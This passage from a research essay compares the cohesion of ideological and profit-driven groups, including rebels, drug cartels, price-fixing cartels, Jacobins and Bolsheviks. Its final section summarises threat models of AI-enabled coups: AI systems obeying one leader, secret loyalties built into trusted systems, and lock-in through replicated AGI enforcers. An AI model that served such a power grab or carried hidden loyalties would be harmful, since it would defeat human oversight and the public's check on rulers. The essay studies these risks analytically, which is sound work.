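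Soules then used the scores to test whether paid recruitment makes rebels fail. He looked at whether each of 424 episodes of conflict ended in a peace agreement or ceasefire, a rebel victory or a government victory, or faded away, though some episodes lacked the data to be analysed. His model estimates how quickly each kind of ending arrives, allowing for factors such as the group's strength, aims and foreign support. One step up the scale towards ideology multiplied the rate of peace agreements by 1.06, rebel victories by 1.31, government victories by 0.99 and fading away by 0.98. He could not distinguish any of these from 1, which would mean no effect.

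Soules acknowledges that he found no evidence for Weinstein's claim, but this is weaker evidence against the claim than it sounds. Over the four steps from pure pay to pure ideology, 1.31 compounds to about 2.9, so the best estimate is that groups recruited by ideology win at nearly three times the rate of groups recruited by pay. But the margin of error runs from less than half the rate to about twenty times it. For peace agreements, the range is narrower, from about two thirds of the rate to a little over twice it.

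A group's strength mattered more clearly. Each step up a five-point scale of strength relative to the government multiplied the rate of victory by 3.4 and of peace agreements by 1.5. Groups that recruited by ideology tended to be better at mobilizing people but worse at obtaining arms and fighting, so the advantages of belief and money may partly cancel out, as Soules expected. Groups that used both kinds of appeal were less likely to suffer total defeat than groups that used only one.

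Soules gives another reason why believers do not do better. Recruits who joined for the whole programme may refuse a compromise, and a government that expects this has less reason to offer one. Radical Islamist groups reached peace agreements at only about half the rate of other groups. A peace deal can also split a group of believers. In 1997, after the Provisional IRA moved towards a settlement in Northern Ireland, some members left and founded the Real IRA. Fighters who make their living from the war also have a reason to reject peace, because it would end their income, but a government can sometimes replace that income.

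The study measures success rather than cohesion. If a group broke into three parts and one later signed a peace agreement, that part would be counted as having a good result. The findings therefore bear on Weinstein's wider claim that paid recruits harm a rebellion, and only indirectly on whether paid groups split more often.

### What extremists offer recruits

Groups with extreme aims have often outgrown moderate ones in recent civil wars, even though most of the people they claim to represent reject those aims. Barbara Walter tries to explain this for Salafi jihadists, militants who want to impose a very strict form of Islamic rule by force, in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017). In her view, their success need not mean that more people have become extreme, because moderate citizens may have practical reasons to support them and leaders may adopt an extreme ideology without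 believing it.

Walter argues that an extreme ideology helps a leader attract and screen fighters. The leader can promise rewards that cost the group nothing, such as a place in paradise, and so recruit without paying much. The ideology's strict rules also screen recruits, as demanding requirements do in churches, and they cost the group less than a training camp because the burden falls on the recruits. Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, tested new members by sending them directly to the front line.

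The third advantage is that extremism can make a leader easier to trust with power. Citizens of a country with corrupt rulers and weak courts have reason to fear that any rebel leader will enrich himself after victory. They have less reason to fear this from a leader who lives by strict rules and whose followers include true believers who would punish him for breaking them. An ordinary citizen might prefer some reform from an extremist to none from a moderate. Walter expects extremism to help rebel groups most where several groups compete for the same supporters, where leaders and recruits know little about one another, and where few institutions restrain those in power.

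Her article illustrates a theory with cases rather than testing it statistically, and some of the cases suggest that money mattered too. She cites William McCants, a historian of the Islamic State, who reports that fighters left the more moderate Free Syrian Army for the Islamic State partly because it was better funded and organised. The Islamic State also relaxed its rules when local support fell. In this respect, the Islamic State looks similar to the mixed recruiters in Soules's data, with a core of believers and a larger number of people who joined because it seemed to be winning.

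A group with an extreme programme is not necessarily driven by its values. If Walter is right, many extremist groups contain pragmatic members who would leave if the group began to lose, and leaders whose convictions nobody can check. Other members trust the true believers, so a cynical leader has a reason to keep them and pretend to agree with them.

### Revolutionary socialists fought longer but won no more often

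During the Cold War, the most ambitious ideological rebels in civil wars were Marxists. In *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2025) examined 178 civil wars between 1944 and 2016. The main rebel group was revolutionary socialist in 41 of them. In these groups, a political party controlled the army, and units typically had a political commissar alongside the military commander. The party also put great effort into teaching its fighters and governing the villages it held. Balcells and Kalyvas expected this to make the groups disciplined, able to survive a long guerrilla war, and more likely to win.

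The first expectation held up fairly well. More than 80% of the revolutionary socialists' wars were guerrilla wars, compared with 61% of non-Marxist separatists' wars. The socialists' wars lasted longer and killed more people in battle, although the difference in deaths became statistically uncertain in the fullest model. They won no more often than other rebels.

Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that revolutionary socialist rebels frightened governments into fighting harder. A regime facing a credible threat of expropriation could raise taxes from worried elites, obtain foreign help and improve rural services. Among governments that did not lose, those that had fought revolutionary socialists gained more administrative capacity than those that had fought other rebels. Revolutionary socialists also tended to fight in countries whose governments were already more capable, so they may have had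 some advantage over other rebels even though they won equally often.

Balcells and Kalyvas examined 12 Marxist rebel groups that had no communist sponsor and found that nearly all behaved like other Marxist rebels. This is evidence against critics who often say that such groups only pretended to believe so that Moscow or Beijing would send weapons. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front lost its communist support after Marxist officers took power in Ethiopia, its enemy, but kept its doctrine and methods. More than half of the revolutionary socialist groups that were active in 1989 and still fighting in 1996 still openly professed the ideology.

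A long war is some evidence of cohesion, since an organisation that had fallen apart could hardly keep fighting for a decade. But rival splinters could also keep the same war going. The sample also leaves out most of the failures. Balcells and Kalyvas note that most revolutionary socialist groups that took up arms never managed to fight a serious insurgency.

In Yugoslavia and Greece during the Second World War, and later in Eritrea, a revolutionary socialist group became stronger than a less ideological rival. Britain at first supported both sides in Yugoslavia and Greece, so foreign aid does not easily explain the result. In all three countries the two groups also fought each other, so the discipline that held the stronger group together did not unite the resistance.

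### When organisations share a creed

An organisation can be united while its wider movement is divided, so unity within organisations and unity between them need separate evidence. Some evidence suggests that Marxist organisations cooperate with each other. Balcells, Chong Chen and Costantino Pischedda found in 2022 that two revolutionary socialist groups were more likely to form an alliance than any other kind of pair, including two groups from the same ethnic community.

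Algeria's civil war is evidence that shared belief does not always hold groups together. It began after the army cancelled an election in January 1992 that the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win. The Front's own army, the Islamic Salvation Army, and the Armed Islamic Group (GIA, from its French initials) both wanted an Islamic state, but the former wanted the party back in politics, while the GIA rejected elections and compromise. In 1994 some of the Front's leaders joined the GIA to unite the rebellion, but the next year the GIA killed several of them, and a number of its regional commanders broke away. The Islamic Salvation Army declared a ceasefire in 1997. The following year another large part of the GIA split off, objecting to the massacres of civilians.

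Hafez (2017), in *Fratricidal Rebels*, argues that a shared origin made the groups more dangerous to each other. Another Islamist could draw fighters from the GIA more easily than a secular nationalist could, because he spoke to the same supporters in the same terms. But the groups disagreed sharply about whom to fight, what to fight for and whom they could legitimately kill. A rival like this threatens both the loyalty of a group's members and its place in the movement. Hafez thinks moderate groups respond by forming alliances or competing for popularity, while extreme ones may kill their rivals.

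Hafez sets his explanation against ones based on power and money. If those were right, rebels would turn on one another when they felt safe from the government, when one group was much stronger than the other, and in areas with oil or other valuable resources. He describes the Algerian case as a test of whether his explanation is plausible, and one war cannot show more than that. His definition of extremism is also close to what he wants to explain. He classifies groups partly by whom they consider a legitimate target, and a group that accepts many targets is already more likely to include its rivals. He answers that he measured extremism before the killing of rivals began. This removes the circularity in timing, but the two ideas are still closely related.

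### Who fought whom in Syria

The data on the Syrian war are much better. Gade, Hafez and Gabbay (2019), in *Fratricide in rebel movements*, collected the rebels' own reports, mostly from social media, of 508 clashes among 30 groups between 2013 and 2015. They scored each group's ideology from 1 to 5 on how sectarian it was, how strict an Islamic state it wanted, and how far it wanted to change Syria's borders. They also estimated each group's size, which ranged from 500 to 40,000 fighters, and recorded which foreign states sponsored it. They left out defections, splits and nonviolent quarrels.

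In their simplest test, Gade and colleagues measured the correlation between the ideologies of the two sides in each clash. A correlation of 1 would mean that groups always fought others with the same ideology, and −1 that they always fought their ideological opposites. The correlation was −0.62. Some negative correlation would arise by chance, because the Islamic State took part in 41% of the clashes and had the most extreme programme. To allow for this, the researchers simulated the war 10,000 times, giving each group about as many fights as it really had but choosing opponents without regard to ideology. The average correlation in the simulations was −0.28, so rebels fought ideological opposites much more than chance would explain. The pattern also held when the researchers removed the Islamic State from the data.

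A second test estimates the effects of ideology, size and sponsorship at the same time. It predicts the square root of the number of clashes between each pair of groups. The units mean little by themselves, but the effects can be compared with each other.

| Feature of the pair | Estimated effect | Effect at the widest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in ideology | 0.034 per point | 0.14 |
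| Difference in size | 0.005 per thousand fighters | 0.20 |
| Same state sponsor | −0.005, indistinguishable from zero | does not apply |
| Same area of operations | 0.067 | does not apply |

Ideological distance predicted clashes in every version of the analysis. Difference in size had the largest potential effect, but this result was less reliable and disappeared in the 2014 data and in some other versions. Groups of unequal strength fought more than equals, perhaps because large groups absorbed small ones. Sharing a foreign sponsor made no difference. Sponsors may have had little control over the groups they armed, or may have supported several groups without caring whether they got on.

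Gade and colleagues do not think that groups already fighting exaggerated their doctrinal differences to justify it, because most of the programmes they used dated from soon after a group's founding, before it had fought its rivals. Rebels might also conceal clashes with ideologically close groups, which would make ideology look more important than it was. To check, they compared their data on the ten most active groups with a separate database of conflicts and found no pair of fighting groups missing from their own data.

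The Syrian and Algerian studies, both of which Hafez helped to write, seem to conflict because they differ in what counts as the same creed. In Algeria the rebels killed people of the same creed, and in Syria they mostly fought people of a different one. But the Syrian scale puts some distance between a Salafist who accepts Syria's borders and a jihadist who wants to abolish them, although both are Islamists. The Algerian groups would also have been some distance apart on a similar scale. The distance between groups' actual positions is therefore more informative than a common label.

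Doctrinal distance does not explain every clash, since the Islamic State and Jabhat al-Nusra were close in doctrine and fought often. Their quarrel began in 2013, when Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who led the future Islamic State, announced that he was absorbing al-Nusra, and its leader refused. Both groups wanted much the same kind of state, but each wanted to command the war for it. Jihadist groups fought one another more than secular nationalists and Kurdish separatists did. A shared goal seems to have protected them less from infighting when that goal allowed only one legitimate ruler.

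### Drug organisations after a capture

Mexican drug organisations, which claim no cause, show how armed groups driven by interest behave. When President Felipe Calderón sent the army against them in 2006, four organisations dominated the trade, based in Sinaloa, Tijuana, Juárez and the Gulf coast. A few years later, the US Drug Enforcement Administration counted seven major ones, and smaller groups multiplied after that. Several of the new organisations had split from the old ones. The Beltrán Leyva brothers left Sinaloa in 2008, after soldiers arrested one of them and the others accused their partner Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, of betraying him. The Zetas, whom the Gulf organisation had recruited from deserters of an elite army unit, broke with it in 2010, after the Gulf leader had gone to prison in the United States.

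A leader's capture is dangerous for a drug trafficking group because much of its order depends on him. He knows the suppliers and the officials, settles disputes between lieutenants, and decides who controls which route. When he is gone, no one guarantees the agreements he backed, and his partners have to wonder who informed on him. Gabriela Calderón and colleagues found in 2015 that homicides rose after the authorities captured or killed a leader, including killings outside the drug trade. The rise is consistent with a struggle over succession, but it doesn't show how often groups split.

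In July 2024, US agents arrested Ismael Zambada, who had founded the Sinaloa organisation with El Chapo, when he landed near El Paso on a private plane with one of El Chapo's sons, Joaquín Guzmán López. Zambada said in a letter that Guzmán López had invited him to a meeting, seized him and flown him across the border. In September the followers of Zambada's family and those of El Chapo's other sons went to war around Culiacán, the state capital, and within a year well over a thousand people had died.

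The open split followed the capture, but if Zambada's account is right, the break had already begun and the capture was part of it. The same may be true in other cases, because police often find a leader when somebody inside gives him up, so an organisation that is already divided is more likely to lose its leader. Captures also don't always break an organisation. Mexico extradited El Chapo in 2017, and apart from a fight with one of his former lieutenants, the main families stayed together for seven more years. A partnership based on money can evidently last a long time, at least when the partners are also bound by family ties and remain useful to one another.

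Groups recruited by belief can also break up when they lose a leader. Peruvian police captured the Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. The next year he called for peace talks from prison, and the party split between those who obeyed him and those who fought on. His followers had treated his reading of Marxism as the party's doctrine, so nobody else had the authority to settle the dispute. The party had depended on one man to interpret its creed, much as the traffickers had depended on one man to enforce their agreements.

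Some groups appealed to both belief and pay. La Familia, a drug organisation in Michoacán, gave its members moral and religious instruction and forbade them to use drugs. After the government announced its leader's death in December 2010, the group split too, and the larger part renamed itself the Knights Templar. The leader was actually alive, and he helped run the new group until soldiers killed him in 2014.

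### Why price-fixing cartels end

A price-fixing cartel is a set of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Every member wants profit and can gain by cheating, selling more than it promised at slightly below the agreed price. Because the agreement is usually illegal, the others can't sue the cheater. Economists therefore long expected cartels to collapse soon after they formed.

The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on cartels in 2006 and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many ended within a year and some lasted for decades. Cheating sometimes ended them, but more often the cause was new firms entering the market, or changes in costs and demand that made the old division of sales unacceptable to at least one member. Cartels lasted longer if they had an organisation that could revise the agreement.

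In a 2011 study of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when sales moved away from the agreed shares. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to end on their own. This may be partly because troubled cartels have more occasions to retaliate, but the findings fit the idea that side payments hold an interest-driven group together better than punishment does.

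The makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, learned this by trial and error. American, Japanese and South Korean producers began fixing prices in 1992 and fell into a price war the following year. They then agreed on how much each could sell, and a firm that sold more than its share was to buy the difference from one that had sold less. This arrangement made cheating pointless and gave nobody a reason to feel betrayed. The cartel ended in 1995, when the FBI raided its members with the help of an executive who had been recording their meetings.

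Much of the modern evidence comes from cartels that the authorities caught, so it omits those that escaped notice, and a police raid is little evidence of how well a cartel's members could agree. Studies of older cartels that operated legally avoid this problem. But those cartels could often write down their agreements, and courts in some countries enforced them, advantages that traffickers and rebels lack.

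### Comparing like with like

If a cartel's average life is five years and its risk of ending is constant, about 20% of cartels end each year. On the same assumption, the secular American communes described earlier dissolved at 16% a year and the religious ones at 4.5%. These rates are a poor guide to whether profit holds people together as well as secular or religious ideals do, because the risk is not constant for either kind of group and a cartel is an alliance of firms that all survive when it ends. Leaving is also harder for a family that may lose its home than for a firm that gives up some profit.

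A cartel is more like an alliance between rebel groups than a single rebel group, which is closer to a drug organisation. Alliances between believers do not appear to hold together better than cartels. The pact that brought the Front's leaders into the GIA lasted about a year and a half before the killings, while the lysine producers settled their price war within months. Two cases prove very little, and the Marxist groups' readiness to form alliances is evidence against this. Still, the firms could repair their agreement by changing a number, which the Algerians could not do.

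There is evidence that individual believers desert less often than paid recruits, but none of these studies shows whether organisations of believers also split less often. Weinstein and Walter wrote about the quality and loyalty of recruits. Balcells and Kalyvas measured how wars went, as did Soules, and Gade and colleagues counted fights between groups that were already separate. Good discipline among the rank and file may even make a split more damaging, because a commander who breaks away can take a loyal unit with him.

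A direct test looks possible. Joo and Mukherjee counted rebel splits from 1980 to 2014, and Soules scored how groups active in much of the same period recruited. Combining the two datasets could show whether groups that recruit by belief split more or less often than groups that recruit by pay. The analysis would have to account for leadership structure, which also affects splits. Separating belief from poverty would be harder, since groups that recruit by belief often can't afford to pay.

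## Does winning power unite a committed group or divide it?

Most rebel groups never defeat their enemy, but those that do must then agree on what they want. Until then, they may have agreed only on what they were against. Research on civil wars suggests that shared danger unites allied organisations and victory sets them quarrelling. Within a single organisation, though, danger seems to divide members.

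### Allies in Syria

Schulhofer-Wohl (2020), in *On-Side fighting in civil war*, tries to explain when armed groups on the same side of a war attack one another. These groups need to survive the war and want power after it. While the enemy can still destroy them, survival comes first, and they cooperate or at least leave one another alone. Once an area is safe, their allies there are mainly competitors for postwar power, and force is an easy way to weaken them. He calls this the threat-absence theory. It applies only if the groups' interests are zero-sum. Where their interests are partly compatible, he expects them to cooperate whether or not the enemy threatens them.

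Suppose three allied militias with strengths of 4, 3 and 3 face a government with a strength of 9. Their combined strength is 10, but any two have at most 7, so they need all three to outmatch the government. If the government's army withdraws, any two can overpower the third. Schulhofer-Wohl notes a similar argument by the political scientist William Riker, that victory in a total war leaves the winning coalition larger than it needs to be, so the former allies fight over the spoils.

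To test the theory in Syria, he needed to know when rebels were safe. He used activists' records of 54,099 civilian deaths between March 2011 and August 2013, which include the cause of each death. Soldiers must be present to shoot or execute a civilian, but they can shell or bomb a town they have lost. A high share of deaths from shelling and bombing therefore suggests that the government no longer controlled the area. He counted rebels as safe once they had taken an area and then fought off an attempt to retake it.

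| Province | When the theory makes fighting between rebels likely | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | After September 2012 | Late October 2012 |
| Hasaka | After November 2012, and again in August 2013 | Late November 2012, and again in mid-July 2013 |
| Idlib | After December 2012 | January 2013 |
| Raqqa | After March 2013, and again in August 2013 | March 2013, and again in August 2013 |
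| Damascus | Unlikely throughout | No fighting |

The best evidence comes from a single district of Aleppo, Sheikh Maqsoud, which overlooks the city. In October 2012 a Kurdish militia fought other rebels who had entered the district. In April 2013, when the government was attacking it heavily, the Kurds gave Arab rebels there ammunition and fought beside them. The ethnic divide and the militia's ideology had not changed. A rebel commander who had survived the siege of Baba Amr, a district of Homs, later lamented the infighting in Raqqa and remembered "how much simpler things were" under siege.

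The theory fits these cases less closely than the table suggests. The clashes in Raqqa began within weeks of the rebels capturing the city, before they had beaten off any attempt to retake it, which is earlier than his rule predicts. The second round of clashes in Hasaka also began in a month when he rates fighting as unlikely. He assumes that the rebels' interests were zero-sum everywhere, on the grounds that the dictatorship had kept them from getting to know one another before the war. Later events also count against the theory. In 2016 two rebel groups in the besieged suburbs east of Damascus fought each other, and hundreds of people died while the government took some of the groups' territory.

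The theory also does not explain which groups fight each other. Gade and colleagues found that Syrian rebels mostly fought groups whose programmes differed from their own. Ideological distance may therefore determine which groups fight each other, and the enemy's strength may determine when.

### When the state attacks a group's supporters

Livia Schubiger's 2023 article, *One for All?*, examines what happens inside a rebel organisation when the state massacres civilians it believes support the group. The article covers 382 groups that fought their governments between 1946 and 2008. The state attacked the supporters of about half of them during a campaign that killed at least 1,000 civilians. Of these groups, 22% later lost a splinter large enough to fight its own war, compared with 5% of the others.

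Schubiger explains this by distinguishing loyalty to one's immediate comrades from loyalty to the organisation. Massacres bring in recruits who want revenge or protection, and who are committed to fighting the state but not to this group. The leaders are on the move and losing contact with their units, so they have less time to screen and teach the recruits. Shared danger also brings the members of each unit closer together. A commander whose men trust him more than the leaders can take them with him when he leaves, and can expect to recruit quickly afterwards. If both loyalties are weak, fighters tend to desert one by one rather than form a rival group.

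The gap between 22% and 5% probably exaggerates the effect. Schubiger counted splits from the start of the killings for groups whose supporters the state had attacked, but for other groups she left out the first five years of the conflict, when many splits may happen. A second analysis avoids this problem by following every group until its first split. In that analysis, the yearly risk of a split was about 1.6 times as high for groups affected by massacres, an estimate that is hard to distinguish from no effect. Controlling for factors such as the group's strength and foreign support raises the figure to about four, but missing data removed most of the observations. Schubiger does not claim to have shown that the massacres caused the splits.

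The Syrian and worldwide findings are compatible, because one concerns relations between organisations and the other concerns relations within them. Rebel groups in a bombarded town may stop fighting one another while each loses control of its own commanders. The threats also differ, since Schulhofer-Wohl studied month-to-month danger to the fighters' own positions, while Schubiger studied attacks on civilians, whose effects can take years to appear. Of the 43 groups that split after such attacks, 25 did so within five years and another ten within ten years. These attacks may also cause some of the later fighting between allies, since each split creates a new organisation that can turn on its parent when the enemy withdraws.

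Repression may do the most damage to groups that have no good way of settling arguments. *Exit, voice, and Islamic activism*, a thesis on the Egyptian Muslim Brothers from 1981 to 2010, argues that the Brothers split when they faced heavy repression and lacked stable, consultative procedures for resolving disputes. This would explain why some members left to form the Wasat party in 1996 rather than earlier, when ideological differences already existed.

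### Regimes that began in revolution

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way think that a violent struggle for power can leave a ruling group united for decades. They call a regime revolutionary if a mass movement overthrew the old order by force and then tried to transform the state and society. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022), they count twenty such regimes since 1900. They found that 71% of revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, against 19% of other authoritarian regimes. If the risk were constant, about 1.1% of the revolutionary regimes and 5.5% of the others would fall each year. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifetimes of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others. This gap is smaller, probably because some revolutionary regimes are still in power.

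Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, argue that regimes such as those in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam survived severe economic and policy failures because of three results of military threat. In their account, a radical new government provokes enemies at home and abroad, who attack it. Fear of annihilation makes the leaders close ranks, and the memory of the war helps keep them together afterwards. The leaders also build a new army and police force staffed by their own people, and the war gives them a reason to destroy rival organisations.

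Levitsky and Way (2012) argue in *Beyond Patronage* that sharing out jobs and money, which many political scientists think keeps ruling parties united, works in ordinary times but is unreliable in a crisis. They compare four African ruling parties that faced economic collapse and strong opposition. Frelimo in Mozambique and ZANU in Zimbabwe, which had come to power through armed struggle, stayed largely intact, while UNIP in Zambia and KANU in Kenya, which had not, fell apart. Four parties is a small sample, and ZANU's unity had limits. In 2017 the army forced out Robert Mugabe in a dispute over who would succeed him, though the party stayed in power.

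One difficulty is defining a revolutionary regime. In Madan's *How good it is to be bad*, a review of Levitsky and Way's book, the political scientist Sheri Berman asks why they include Bolivia and Nicaragua, where change was moderate, but leave out Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany. Levitsky and Way exclude the fascist regimes because they came to power through existing institutions. Both had united elites and strong security forces, but a world war they had started destroyed them. With only twenty revolutionary regimes, reclassifying one can change the share that survived by about five percentage points.

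Another difficulty is that few of the regimes fit the whole explanation. In his 2023 review of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Martin Dimitrov points out that only six of the twenty had a cohesive elite, a loyal security apparatus and no independent centres of power. Five of the six were communist, and the sixth, Angola, was nearly so. He adds that most of the communist regimes of Eastern Europe also had all three, although they did not begin in revolutions. This suggests that communist party organisation produced some of the effects that Levitsky and Way attribute to revolutionary war. They excluded the Eastern European regimes as foreign-controlled, which is defensible, since most of them collapsed in 1989 once the Soviet Union would no longer defend them.

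A regime can last without a united leadership. Levitsky and Way count Eritrea and Rwanda as durable but not cohesive. Eritrea's rulers are the former EPLF, which became very united during its long war. In 2001, a few months after a second war with Ethiopia ended, fifteen senior members of the ruling party published a letter criticising President Isaias Afwerki. The police arrested eleven of them, and the government has never put them on trial.

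### The Jacobins, 1793–94

The Jacobins, a French political club, split before they governed. In 1791 most of the club's deputies left to found a rival club because they opposed a campaign to remove the king. The remaining members and those who joined later gained control of France on 2 June 1793, when armed Parisians surrounded the National Convention, the elected assembly, and forced it to arrest 29 leading deputies of the Girondin faction, several of whom had once been Jacobins. France was at war with most of its neighbours, and much of the west was in revolt. Several large cities, including Lyon and Marseille, also rose against the new government.

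The Convention governed through a Committee of Public Safety, which had twelve members from September. They divided the work, with one in charge of the armies, for example, and another in charge of food. They disagreed about many things, but all of them stayed in office through the worst months of the war. By the end of December the government had retaken Lyon and Toulon, destroyed the main rebel army in the west and driven the Austrians out of Alsace.

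The government had already guillotined the leading Girondins at the end of October, before most of these victories. About three months after the last of them, it began to kill its own allies. Georges Danton and his friends thought the victories allowed the government to relax the Terror, its campaign of arrests and executions. Jacques Hébert and his followers wanted to take it further. The Committee sent Hébert's group to the guillotine in March 1794 and Danton's in April. Competition over who was the purer revolutionary made this policy dispute worse. While the enemy was winning, nobody had to decide when the emergency would end, but victory made the question urgent.

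This timing fits the threat-absence theory. In late June the army's victory at Fleurus ended the danger of invasion, and Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member, was overthrown a month later. But the Jacobins had removed the Girondins in June 1793, when the danger was close to its worst. Also, the theory was meant to explain separate armed groups, so it may not apply to factions in a single assembly.

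The Jacobins were united partly by agreement, since they all wanted to win the war and save the republic, but after April 1794 they were united mostly by fear. The Convention approved Danton's arrest without a dissenting vote, and four months later many of the same deputies voted just as readily to arrest Robespierre. On 26 July he had told them there were traitors in the assembly and on its committees, but refused to name them. Any deputy who had quarrelled with him could suppose he was one of them. The men who brought Robespierre down included some who wanted the Terror to end and others who thought him too moderate. They guillotined him on 28 July, along with 21 of his supporters.

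### The Bolsheviks, from the ban on factions to the purges

The Russian party had split in 1903 over its rules and its newspaper's editors, but it did not split during the civil war of 1918–20, although its members argued openly. In 1918 a faction under Nikolai Bukharin attacked Lenin's peace with Germany in its own journal. Other groups objected to employing the old army's officers, and the Workers' Opposition wanted trade unions to run industry. Nearly all of these critics stayed in the party. The danger seems to have kept together people who disagreed, which supports Levitsky and Way's argument.

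The Bolshevik party's tenth congress ordered all factions to dissolve in March 1921. The Bolsheviks had beaten the main enemy armies by then, but they still faced a sailors' revolt at the Kronstadt naval base and peasant risings in several provinces. A secret clause allowed the leadership to expel members of the Central Committee, the party's leading body between congresses, by a two-thirds vote. The delegate Karl Radek said that the rule might one day be used against those voting for it, but he supported it because he thought a divided party more dangerous than a mistaken leadership. The party expelled him in 1927, and he died in a labour camp in 1939.

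Much of the unity of 1921 was real. Many delegates who disliked the ban accepted it, and the same congress elected Alexander Shlyapnikov, a leader of the Workers' Opposition, to the Central Committee. Lenin tried to expel him a few months later and narrowly failed. But the ban made it hard to tell later whether members agreed, because organising opposition was now against the rules.

The Bolshevik party grew from some tens of thousands of members at the beginning of 1917 to about 700,000 in 1921, so most members had joined when it already held power or was close to it. As general secretary from 1922, Joseph Stalin had great influence over appointments and, unlike the leaders of a poor sect, could reward support with jobs.

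As the threat-absence theory would suggest, the Bolshevik leaders fought one another hardest in the 1920s, when no army threatened to overthrow them. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev first helped Stalin defeat Trotsky and then joined Trotsky against Stalin. Bukharin helped Stalin defeat all three, then lost his place in the leadership in 1929. They disagreed about real questions, such as how fast to industrialise and how to treat the peasants. Stalin later adopted a harsher version of policies he had opposed, which suggests that power mattered more to him than these positions, though he may also have changed his mind when grain supplies fell.

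By the party congress of 1934, former opponents were making speeches in praise of Stalin. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, said in 1956 that the police had later arrested 1,108 of the congress's 1,966 delegates, and had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected there. Most of these people had supported Stalin against the oppositions of the 1920s, so the purge went far beyond removing dissenters. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might turn against him during it, which would mean that an outside threat made the killing worse.

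The Soviet case is therefore a poor example of an elite united by a common enemy, although it is one of the six that meet all of Levitsky and Way's conditions. Fear of counter-revolution probably did keep the Bolsheviks together until about 1921. After that, the leadership stayed united by removing people, and by 1938 it had killed so many that few of the surviving leaders had made the revolution.

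### What it costs to leave

A ruling party can have few defectors because its members agree or because they can't afford to leave. In the model of a line of doctrine, a member with B = 5 and k = 1 stays as long as the official line is within 5 steps of his own view, because he gets 0 if he leaves. If leaving also costs him C, he stays as long as

|x − L| ≤ (B + C)/k

If leaving a sect would lose him his friends, that loss might count as 3, and he tolerates a distance of 8. If leaving would lose him his job, his home and possibly his life, the loss might count as 50, and he tolerates a distance of 55. Since the line is only 10 long, he stays whatever he believes. A low rate of defection is therefore fairly good evidence of agreement in a political sect whose members can stop coming to meetings, but almost no evidence of it in a party that controls the police.

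A few small groups, such as the United Red Army, have also made leaving deadly, but a state can do so on a much larger scale and beyond its borders. Ignace Reiss, a Soviet intelligence officer in Western Europe, broke with Stalin in July 1937 and declared his support for Trotsky's movement. Soviet agents killed him in Switzerland within two months.

When leaving is impossible, a frightened member can keep quiet or try to remove the leader. Suppose he thinks he has a 40% chance of being executed if he keeps quiet and a 30% chance if he joins a plot. He has reason to join, even if he agrees with everything the leader believes. Robespierre's speech about unnamed traitors raised the risk of keeping quiet for many deputies at once, and they could still meet and vote. Stalin's colleagues had similar reasons to be afraid, but he controlled the police, destroyed his victims in stages and had the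 others sign the orders.

Losing a leadership struggle in the Soviet Communist Party became less dangerous after Stalin died in 1953. In 1957 most of the party's top leaders voted to dismiss Khrushchev, but he appealed to the Central Committee and won. He sent one opponent to Mongolia as ambassador and two others to run industrial plants. Seven years later his colleagues voted him out, and he retired on a pension. The party could now change its leader without killing anyone, but officials who left the party still lost their careers.

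Leaving the Soviet Communist Party became much safer under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s. In December 1989 most of the Lithuanian Communist Party broke away to form an independent party, the first large open split in decades. Millions of members had left by the summer of 1991. Their departure suggests that the party's later unity had depended heavily on the penalties for leaving, though it shows little about what the Bolsheviks of 1921 believed, since nearly all of them were dead.

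## Would a value-driven group controlling advanced AI be more cohesive than an interest-driven one?

Every ruling party described so far needed thousands of people to carry out its orders, and those people could refuse. The Soviet leaders depended on policemen, clerks and factory managers, and Robert Mugabe fell when his own army turned on him. Advanced AI could weaken this dependence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that a few people could use AI to seize a state, even a democratic one, because AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal now stops coups. The head of a government or company might staff it with systems that obey only him. Somebody might build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else trusts. Or a small group might keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to plan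 the coup.

A group that took power this way might also be able to keep it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how it could do so using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. In the summary given by Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay in its 2025 series *Better Futures*, the rulers write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and make the AI-run police and armed forces obey that AGI. They store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy it. From time to time they reload the original to check whether the working copies have drifted from their purpose.

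AI does not yet replace staff on anything like this scale. AI companies say their own systems now write much of their code, but these claims are self-reported and concern only software, so they are poor evidence about whether AI could run a police force.

None of the Forethought works compares the cohesion of value-driven and interest-driven groups, so any answer is an inference from their arguments and from the history of groups without AI. Suppose that ten people jointly control the AI systems that run a state, and that the systems obey them, which nobody can yet guarantee. The ten might be members of a movement that wants everyone to live in a certain way, or executives and officers who want wealth, office and safety.

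### Who could still break away

In the past a dissenter needed followers, money and a place to meet, but under AI control he needs AI systems. A minister who resigns in protest takes nothing with him and can do little harm, while a member who holds the codes for half of an automated army can leave with half the army without persuading a single soldier. How the ten divide control therefore matters a great deal. Any one of them can start a war if each commands his own systems, but if every order needs six approvals, a dissenter cannot use the systems unless five others join him.

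The same change removes one of the best reasons for an interest-driven group to stay together. The three thieves in the earlier example could share their takings stably only while they needed one another. If AI drives the car and opens the safe, two thieves can earn nearly as much as three, and some pair will always do better by dropping the third. The executives and officers are in the same position once nobody needs their skills. But such groups do save on wages, and they no longer have to worry about hired men deserting when the fighting gets worse.

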